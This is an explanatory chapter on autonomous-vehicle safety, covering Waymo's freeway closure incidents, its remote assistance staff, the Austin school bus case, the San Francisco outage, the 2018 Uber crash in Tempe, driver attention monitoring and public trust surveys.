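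The DMV cited two recent incidents. In one, three cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates this to 5 November, so those cars would be among the eight in the table, not the three that followed on 9 November.

The other incident, on 6 November, involved a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all the traffic on a freeway so that someone can work safely on the road ahead. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes patrol cars zigzagging across the lanes with their lights on, which confuses some human drivers the first time they see it, although most stay behind. On Interstate 280, officers had stopped traffic to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* reports that a Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitated,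 and gave up after an officer swerved into the gap. Nobody could have put this boundary on a map, because it consisted of a few moving police cars and lasted only until the debris was gone. Passing the patrol cars in a traffic break is dangerous because workers further along believe the road is empty.

None of the 11 entries since 1 October caused a collision or an injury. That is reassuring, but as with Ran's safe returns from under the ice, 11 entries are too few to rule out a high risk, perhaps even a 24% chance of injury per entry. The clustering weakens the evidence further, since several cars driving into the same closure on the same night are not independent tests.

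A stronger argument against the order is that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) summarises a study that found 68% fewer. If that advantage holds on freeways, some passengers are now travelling there with more dangerous human drivers. But the figure is an average across the cars' driving in four cities and, like the factory cart's average earlier, is a poor guide to any one condition. Judging the order's effect on safety would require comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on freeways alone.

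The order fits the available evidence better than a complete ban would have. California barred the cars from the kind of road where they had repeatedly failed but let them continue on city streets, where Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week. Lee and See would call this specificity. However, the order came late, since the same fault had already appeared in April and May and had returned after the software fix.

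On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for the closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo had finished updating its cars for the intersection problem on 6 November. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, suggested in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the company had also sent out a fix for the freeway incidents, but Waymo said it was still working on that fix. The DMV will lift its order only after reviewing evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. At the end of November, the cars were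 still off the freeways.

### Why the cars drove past the cones

Waymo said its cars entered construction zones in May because the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the invented example, the first cause corresponds to an estimate of 20% that should have been 90%, and the second to a penalty of 30 that should have been 100. The June software addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if the software is late to recognise the zone.

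The entries in October and November show that this remedy was incomplete, but not which part failed. The cars may have missed the closures, or recognised them but ranked another danger higher. They may also have met arrangements of cones and signs unlike those Waymo had used to test the update.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, suspects that the deeper cause is Waymo's move towards "end-to-end" AI, which learns to drive from examples instead of following rules that engineers have written. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* summarises his argument that such a system can mishandle subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, because it has trouble with familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. A person who knows what cones are for understands that a wide gap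 in a row of them is not a place to drive, but a system trained mostly on examples where cars drive through open gaps may treat this one the same way.

That account fits the cars that drove between cones on 18 May, but it fits the Phoenix entries less well because those cars drove past signs that closed the ramp. A system with hand-written rules could also make either of the mistakes Waymo described if its engineers wrote a poor rule for recognising closures or ranked the hazards badly.

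Waymo would also dispute the label. Its early software used many specialised models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a traffic light turned green, and the company later moved away from that design. But in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai criticises competitors for depending on single end-to-end systems and says that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Koopman's explanation is a plausible but untested hypothesis from an expert outside the company. A fair test would be to run the older and newer software through recordings of the same closures and count the mistakes.

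Koopman's criticism of the limits themselves has better support. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, published in June 2026, Koopman argued that short-term operating restrictions are hard to make work because a company has to track every relevant hazard as it appears. By then, Waymo had kept operating after a quick fix in three cases, involving construction zones, flooded roads and stopped school buses, and had further incidents each time. Koopman asked why anyone should expect the next quick fix to succeed. Five months later, the limits of 6 November failed within three days.

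The argument explains the April and November failures better than the October ones. By October, Waymo had changed both its driving software and its lists of closures, but the cars still drove into closed roads. With better tracking of roadworks, the cars would encounter fewer closures, but they would still have to recognise unreported ones.

Companies sometimes call such situations "edge cases", meaning events so unusual that engineers did not plan for them. A federal regulator rejected that description for emergency scenes in a letter to Waymo in July. It does not fit roadworks either, because a fleet that uses freeways every day will regularly meet closed lanes, even though they are rare in any given mile.

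### Flooded roads

The flooded-road recall involved a different failure, because the car recognised the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going, and the flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

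Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle. Software that stopped for all standing water would strand cars in every heavy rainstorm, and on a faster road a stopped car could be hit from behind. The software therefore has to estimate depth from the surface of the water, which is difficult for human drivers too. In this case the car slowed but did not stop, which was the wrong response to deep water.

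Waymo tightened its limits the same day, keeping cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, with these limits as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were again entering flooded streets.

The weather limits shared a weakness with the freeway limits. Waymo could not map the actual hazard, so it used information that usually goes with it, such as a forecast of heavy rain or a record of which roads tend to flood. Such a limit will close some roads that stay dry and leave open some that flood for another reason, such as a blocked drain. Widening it catches more of the floods but cancels more trips, and pausing service across a city is the extreme case. JPL accepts false alarms from Perseverance's safety check for a similar reason, but a false alarm there only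 makes the rover take a detour, whereas Waymo loses fares and its passengers have to find another way home.

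## Remote staff who help driverless cars

A driverless car's software cannot always determine which lane a row of cones closes. If it registers uncertainty, it can send a question to a person, who may be in another state or country. This remote assistance lets a company run cars in places where the software can't yet handle everything alone. But it doesn't help when the software makes an error without registering uncertainty, because no question is sent.

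### One request, step by step

The question about cones is an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). Aurora's driverless trucks also request help with unusual road closures, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Interiano, an Aurora executive, wrote it in reply to Edward Markey, a US senator who sent the same questions to seven companies in February 2026. Waymo's reply to Markey describes how the company handles a request for help.

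The request goes to an available worker who has passed the tests for that type of question. Workers return to a common pool after each answer. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose.

Often the worker only has to answer a question, for example by confirming which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the worker can request a particular lane or propose a path. In an example from Waymo, a car on a narrow, blocked street has to make room for a truck, and the worker guides it onto a private driveway, which the software would normally avoid. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car sends its own plan with the request, and the worker approves it or suggests a different one.

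At Waymo, an exchange between a car and a remote worker takes seconds on average, and the company says the car resolves most of its requests for help before a worker answers. The car also sends some requests when it could confidently proceed without help, as an extra check.

When a proposed path arrives, the software compares it with current sensor data. In one Waymo video, a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path, so the car waits for the road to clear and then follows the path. The car can also reject a path and stay where it is, and Waymo may then have to send someone to drive it away.

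All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more convincing when remote staff suggest a path than when they answer a question about the scene. The software can check whether a cyclist is in the suggested path, but if it requested help because it could not interpret traffic cones, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about them.

### Driving a car from a distance

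Remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote assistance, because the worker steers using live video. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. An ROV pilot has an easier task because a cable carries the video and there is no traffic to avoid.

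Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to say that its staff may take direct control of a car. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car, and says staff do not drive its cars remotely in normal operation. A worker can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then exceed 10 mph.

Remote workers have crashed Tesla's cars at least three times, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). One drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. In May 2026, a worker trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

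Electrek notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Three crashes would be alarming in ten takeovers but not in 10,000, and Tesla does not publish the total number of takeovers. The speed limit kept the impacts slow.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

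### What seven companies told a senator

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February and published his findings on 31 March. None of them would say how often its remote staff help its cars.

Waymo said in its letter that how often its cars request remote help is a trade secret, because the figure would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also argued that a raw count of requests reveals little about the software, because the cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility replied that its rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way to count requests. Nuro warned that publishing operational details could create security weaknesses, and Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Tesla did not answer the question and cited trade secrets in general terms.

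Motional gave only the share of its remote interactions that involved unusual stationary obstacles, which was about 90% in 2022 and has since fallen to about 6%. Its cars have probably become much better at getting around obstacles, but the total number of interactions could still have risen, so the figure does not show that the cars need less help overall.

May Mobility has a point that companies may count requests for help differently. A company that counted only the requests its staff answered would look better than one that counted every request. A common definition would solve this, but a low count could still mean either that the cars are capable or that they fail to detect when they need help. Without any figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of a fleet's good record depends on its staff, or how the cars would perform if those staff were unavailable.

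The companies disclosed more about who their workers are and how quickly the connection carries a message.

| Company | Where staff work | Typical one-way delay | Staff with US driving licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | All |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | All |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nearly all |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | All |
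| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | All |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | About half |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | All |

Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines partly because of the longer communication delay. Waymo replies that the delay depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an exchange that takes several seconds, though it would matter much more if these workers were driving the cars.

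The objection about licences is stronger, because the right answer can depend on local traffic law. Waymo requires its overseas workers to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them in the traffic rules of the places where the cars operate. It leaves collisions and other complex events to a team in the United States. Comparing error rates across the centres would show whether this is enough, but Waymo has not published those rates.

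Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. No federal standard covers shifts, licences or delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator was preparing legislation and had asked NHTSA to investigate.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which draws on video of the scene.

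Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked a US licence or had seen out-of-date pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation. The worker was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the bus was still stopped with its arms out when the car drove on, so a short delay in the pictures would have made little difference.

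The wording of the question may have contributed to the worker's answer. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. The worker may also have seen other cars passing and assumed that traffic was free to move. Both explanations are guesses, since the NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the answer.

Better answers from staff might not have solved Waymo's wider problem with school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen such violations in Austin by the time the investigation opened that month. The company had already recalled its cars to change the software. It is not public how many of the other violations followed a worker's advice.

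### How a human check can add errors

In Austin, the car had made the right decision before it requested help. A hypothetical example shows how a check by a fairly reliable person can lead to more errors. Suppose a car meets 1,000 school buses with active signals. On its own, its software would correctly wait for 990 and illegally pass ten. Suppose also that workers answer correctly 98% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

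| Who decides | Buses passed illegally |
|---|---:|
| Software alone | 10 |
| Worker always has the final say | 20 |
| Car passes only if software and worker agree that it may | 0.2 |

Giving the worker the final say doubles violations, because a person who is right 98% of the time is overruling software that is right 99% of the time. If the car requested help only in confusing scenes in which its software was right 80% of the time, the same worker would cut violations from 200 to 20 per 1,000 scenes. Remote help therefore works best in cases that people judge better than the software does. When Waymo's cars request help even though they could proceed confidently, a wrong answer is more likely to replace a good decision.

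Requiring agreement almost eliminates the violations, but the car will sometimes wait for a bus whose signals are off. That delay matters little compared with the children's safety, though waiting can cause harm in other situations.

The figure of 0.2 is also optimistic, because the worker looks through the car's own cameras. Glare that hides a stop arm from the software may hide it from the worker too. The worker also joins partway through and has only seconds to understand the scene. Waymo assesses its staff on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to answer before they have looked properly.

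### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But during the outage they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the reply.

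According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though some were due to ordinary traffic or other causes. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

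Waymo robotaxis stalled more than 1,500 times, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports this as the number of robotaxis that stalled. Only 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area at the time, so some must have stalled more than once.

The delays also affected emergency services. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect these callers to a person within 30 seconds. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority.

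A company can normally manage with far fewer workers than cars because the cars need help at different times. Waymo has not published its request rate, so the following calculation takes its 70 or so workers and 3,000 cars and assumes that every car is on the road, that each sends one request an hour that a worker has to answer, and that each answer takes 30 seconds of work:

workers busy on average = 3,000 cars × 1 request per hour × 0.5 minutes ÷ 60 = 25

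Requests will sometimes bunch together by chance, but if they arrive independently, more than 40 will be open at once only about 0.2% of the time. A staff of 70 would have plenty of spare capacity.

That reasoning fails when one event makes many cars request help at the same time. In the table, each answer is again assumed to take 30 seconds, and all 70 workers are assumed to be free when the requests arrive.

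| Situation | Workers needed to avoid a queue | When the last car gets its answer, with 70 workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary hour | About 40 | After about 30 seconds |
| 829 cars ask at once | 829 | After 6 minutes |
| All 3,000 cars ask at once | 3,000 | After about 21 minutes |

No company would employ one remote worker per car to handle a surge in requests for help, since most of the workers would have nothing to do on a normal day. Companies instead have to prevent the surge or make sure the cars can wait safely.

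A shortage of workers may not fully explain what happened in San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had taken a worker 30 seconds, 70 people could have done all the work, about 58 hours in total, in 50 minutes. The requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer to answer, or only some of the workers may have been certified to handle them.

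Poor management of the queue is another possibility. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo published its explanation, suggests that a bad system for sorting and assigning requests can lead to ever longer delays. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If workers answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until they have helped the one in front. Philip Koopman similarly called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' own software, according to Fortune (2025).

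Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its service was new, and says the step worked in smaller outages. By December 2025, the company was relying too heavily on staff being free whenever a car sent a request. It may also have trusted its software too little, if the cars could have crossed most of the dark junctions without help. The 7,000 crossings suggest they could have, but Waymo has not said how many a worker confirmed.

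Since then, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added.

These changes address the cause of one surge. An earthquake could damage roads as well as cut the power, and Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope. An earthquake could also bring down the wireless network, leaving the cars with no remote help.

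Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. In San Francisco, however, some waited in the road for an answer that was only delayed. Smith says a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, because a Level 4 system has to reach a safe state without human help. Aurora says its trucks would pull off the freeway if nobody answered, whatever the reason. That may be harder for a robotaxi at a jammed city junction, where other stalled robotaxis may block its way to the kerb.

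## Too much trust and too little

Remote staff help a driverless car only when it sends them a request. A safety driver gets no such prompt. She has to spot mistakes that the software has not detected and correct them within seconds, perhaps after hours with nothing to correct. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down towards her phone.

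### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system was travelling at about 44 mph, at night on a lit road, when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle crossed in front of it where there was no crosswalk.

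| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car or driver did |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Driver had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Kept going |
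| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Too late to steer; one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Alarm sounded; software planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Driver turned the wheel |

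The car's radar detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, but the software never predicted her path correctly. It based its predictions on an object's type and recent positions. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so although she was walking steadily across the road, it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber's engineers also had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for such people, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

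If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software was designed to wait one second while it checked that the hazard was real. In that second, the car covered about 19 metres and gave the driver no warning. The software would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It calculated that hard braking could not, so it planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

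Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The company relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies.

It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre also found, in a track test with a dummy, that an ordinary XC90 would stop in time or slow considerably.

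The safety driver was therefore the last protection. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

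Uber had made that failure more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Over the previous ten months or so, the company had caught 18 safety drivers using their phones. Most checks followed a complaint, so that number doesn't measure how common the habit was, but it was reason enough to check at random. Parasuraman and Riley would class this job design as abuse of automation.

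After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Why it is hard to watch a good machine

Supervising a car can be harder than driving it, even for someone who is trying. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that when people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks that link. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that drivers' gaze then wanders more widely, and that they look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger may appear.

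Reliability makes the problem worse. The NTSB cites research from industrial monitoring, aviation and shipping in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare. Someone who checks a machine for hours and finds nothing wrong has little reason to think the next check will be useful.

Tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) show how this can happen. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, so a human driver has to watch the road throughout. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that drivers from AMCI, a car-testing firm, had to intervene more than 75 times in 1,000 miles in 2024. That is about once every 13 miles, or every 26 minutes at 30 mph. If the system became ten times better, a driver would go more than four hours between interventions, and most trips would pass without one. After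 testing a newer version over another 1,000 miles, AMCI (2026) reported a dramatic improvement and warned that this would tend to lull drivers into supervising less closely.

A system that makes fewer errors will reduce crashes only if its driver's attention doesn't fall too far. Suppose an early version makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and the driver misses 2% of them, which leads to two crashes. A later version makes ten errors over the same distance. If the driver now misses 10% of them, there is one crash, fewer than before even though the driver is less attentive. If the driver misses 30%, there are three. Evidence that drivers are distracted therefore doesn't by itself show that a system causes more crashes.

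Fading attention does not fully explain the Tempe crash either, because the safety driver put her phone in the console before she left the garage. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which may have convinced her that it was safe to look away. Breaks and shorter shifts help a tired person concentrate, but they do little to stop someone from deciding not to watch.

### Owners who learn what the monitor wants

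Car owners have less training than Uber's staff and no supervisor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for a month to study how owners' habits might develop. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of these studies.

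In one study, 29 people spent a month driving a Volvo whose driver assistance required them to keep their hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than off. Volvo updated the software during the research, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. Distraction increased over the month in the first two groups. It did not increase in the third, which had the newest attention reminders, but those drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways, so they could not tell whether the new software had made any difference.

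The other study followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, an older driver assistance system. When the system did not detect hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. In just over 12,000 miles, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%.

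Escalations fell because the drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to silence the alarm, not because they had become more attentive. Around the time of each reminder, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. The study had only 14 volunteers, one of whom caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the percentages may not apply to Tesla owners generally, but it shows how people can satisfy a monitor without paying attention.

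A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a stricter check on attention, but it also has weaknesses. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the software braked. Each time, another driver had just swerved around the stationary car, and the NTSB found that the Ford drivers also had adequate opportunity to avoid it.

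Ford's monitor restarted its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced at the road. If the timer allowed five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and then back for half a second would spend 89% of the time looking away and never hear an alert. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's screen, with only brief glances at the road. In Philadelphia, the monitor would have allowed the driver to look at a phone held in line with the road. Over-trust was only part of the cause there, since she was also drunk and driving at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone.

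Partial driving automation systems differ widely in how soon they alert a distracted driver. When a test driver looked away and held a foam block in both hands, Lexus's system gave an audible and a visual alert after four seconds, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Seven other systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres.

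### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's newer system also drives on city streets, so owners can use it for nearly a whole trip. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) quotes an Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates he relies on it about 95% of the time. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), based on interviews with 17 users, describes some who said they used it at least 90% of the time. Heavy use does not prove over-trust, because a driver can use the system all day and still watch it properly.

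Some people also appear not to watch the system. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with the system on, though they had not confirmed that it was active. A congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. The videos show that such misuse happens, but they don't establish how common it is in a fleet that drives billions of miles a year.

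Tesla monitors drivers mainly through a cabin camera. According to its manual, this monitoring does not work if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In a 2023 recall, Tesla strengthened Autopilot's safeguards against misuse, but NHTSA has found crashes in cars that had already received the remedy.

Tesla has also sent drivers mixed messages. In December 2025, when asked whether drivers could text while using the system, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", although nearly every US state bans texting while driving. In November 2026, Musk promoted the system as a way to make older people safer. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) points out that the drivers who most need the system may be the least able to supervise it, and that Tesla's fine print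 still requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road.

Even an attentive driver needs accurate information. A Belgian road safety group drove a Tesla about 400 kilometres in July 2026. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. The screen often gave the limit as 50 even when it showed the car had recognised the 30 sign, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). A driver who relied on that display would see no reason to slow down.

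By contrast, Tesla's own figures show that cars using the system travelled about 6 million miles per serious collision over twelve months in North America, compared with about 2 million for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features (Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*). In Europe, the company reports 67% fewer fatigue-related events on motorways when drivers use the system (*Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa*, 2026).

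Both sets of evidence could be right. Drivers may pay less attention while the software prevents more crashes than their inattention causes. Owners may also tend to use the system on easier roads, which would make it look safer than it is. In either case, the figures measure the software with human drivers supervising it, so they don't show that an owner can safely sleep while it drives.

### What people say about driverless cars

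Surveys suggest that the American public trusts self-driving vehicles too little. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks people whether they would trust riding in one or be afraid to. In January 2025, 13% said they would trust it and about six in ten were afraid (Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). In 2021, 14% said they would trust it and 54% were afraid, according to Kelley Blue Book.

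The 2025 figure is four points above the 9% recorded in 2024. AAA surveyed only 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points (Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*), and four points is close to the smallest change that two surveys of that size could reliably detect. It is safer to conclude that trust stayed low for four years, while driverless taxis spread to more cities, than that it recovered in 2025.

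A larger survey gave more favourable results. In February and March 2026, researchers asked 8,567 adults how comfortable they would feel in several situations involving an autonomous vehicle. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that 24.7% would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone. That is nearly twice AAA's figure for trust, but the difference may be due as much to the different wording of the question as to the year between the surveys.

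Neither result shows how many people trust the cars too little, because both questions were about self-driving vehicles in general. If Waymo's cars do crash less than human drivers, as the study mentioned earlier found, someone who refuses a Waymo and takes a more dangerous ride with a human driver is relying on the machine too little. But people in towns without robotaxis can be nervous about self-driving cars without having turned down a safer ride.

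People's stated views also differ from their behavior. About 7% of adults had ridden in a self-driving car. Of those, 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. These figures imply that about four in five of the people who feel comfortable have never taken a ride, probably because few cities have a service, and that about 2% of all adults have taken one but still would not say they felt comfortable riding alone. In January 2025, 53% told AAA they would not ride in a self-driving vehicle (CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey*), but some of them may accept a ride when a car is available and their friends are getting in.

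### How experience and news change trust

Batur and Pendyala found that experience predicted comfort better than any other factor, but the gap between 72% and 21% does not prove that a ride changes people's minds. They compared different people at one moment, and those who already felt comfortable were more likely to take a ride. An earlier AAA survey has the same weakness. It found that people who used driver assistance were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars (Insurance Journal, 2019), but people who trust the technology are also more likely to buy it.

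Simulator experiments can separate the effect of an experience from differences in who chooses to have it, because researchers decide what each person experiences. Kraus and colleagues measured people's trust repeatedly during automated drives and found that it rose while the system worked, dropped after a malfunction and recovered once the system was working again. When the researchers told people about the system's limits beforehand, a malfunction caused no such drop. Participants in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so the results may not carry over to real roads.

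News of a crash can affect trust among people who have never used the technology. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. After the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash the same month, the figure was 73%, according to Automotive Fleet. AAA surveyed different people each time and had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news, so the crashes may not explain the whole increase.

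The increase also showed little of the specificity that Lee and See recommend. The Tempe crash was strong evidence against Uber's test programme, which relied on an inattentive person and had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking. The crash was much weaker evidence about companies with different software and better supervision.

Experience can also lead people to trust a machine more than the evidence supports. In the 2026 survey, people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to say they would be more willing to cross the street in front of one than in front of a car with a human driver. But passengers learn almost nothing from a few smooth rides about how the car responds to someone who steps into the road.

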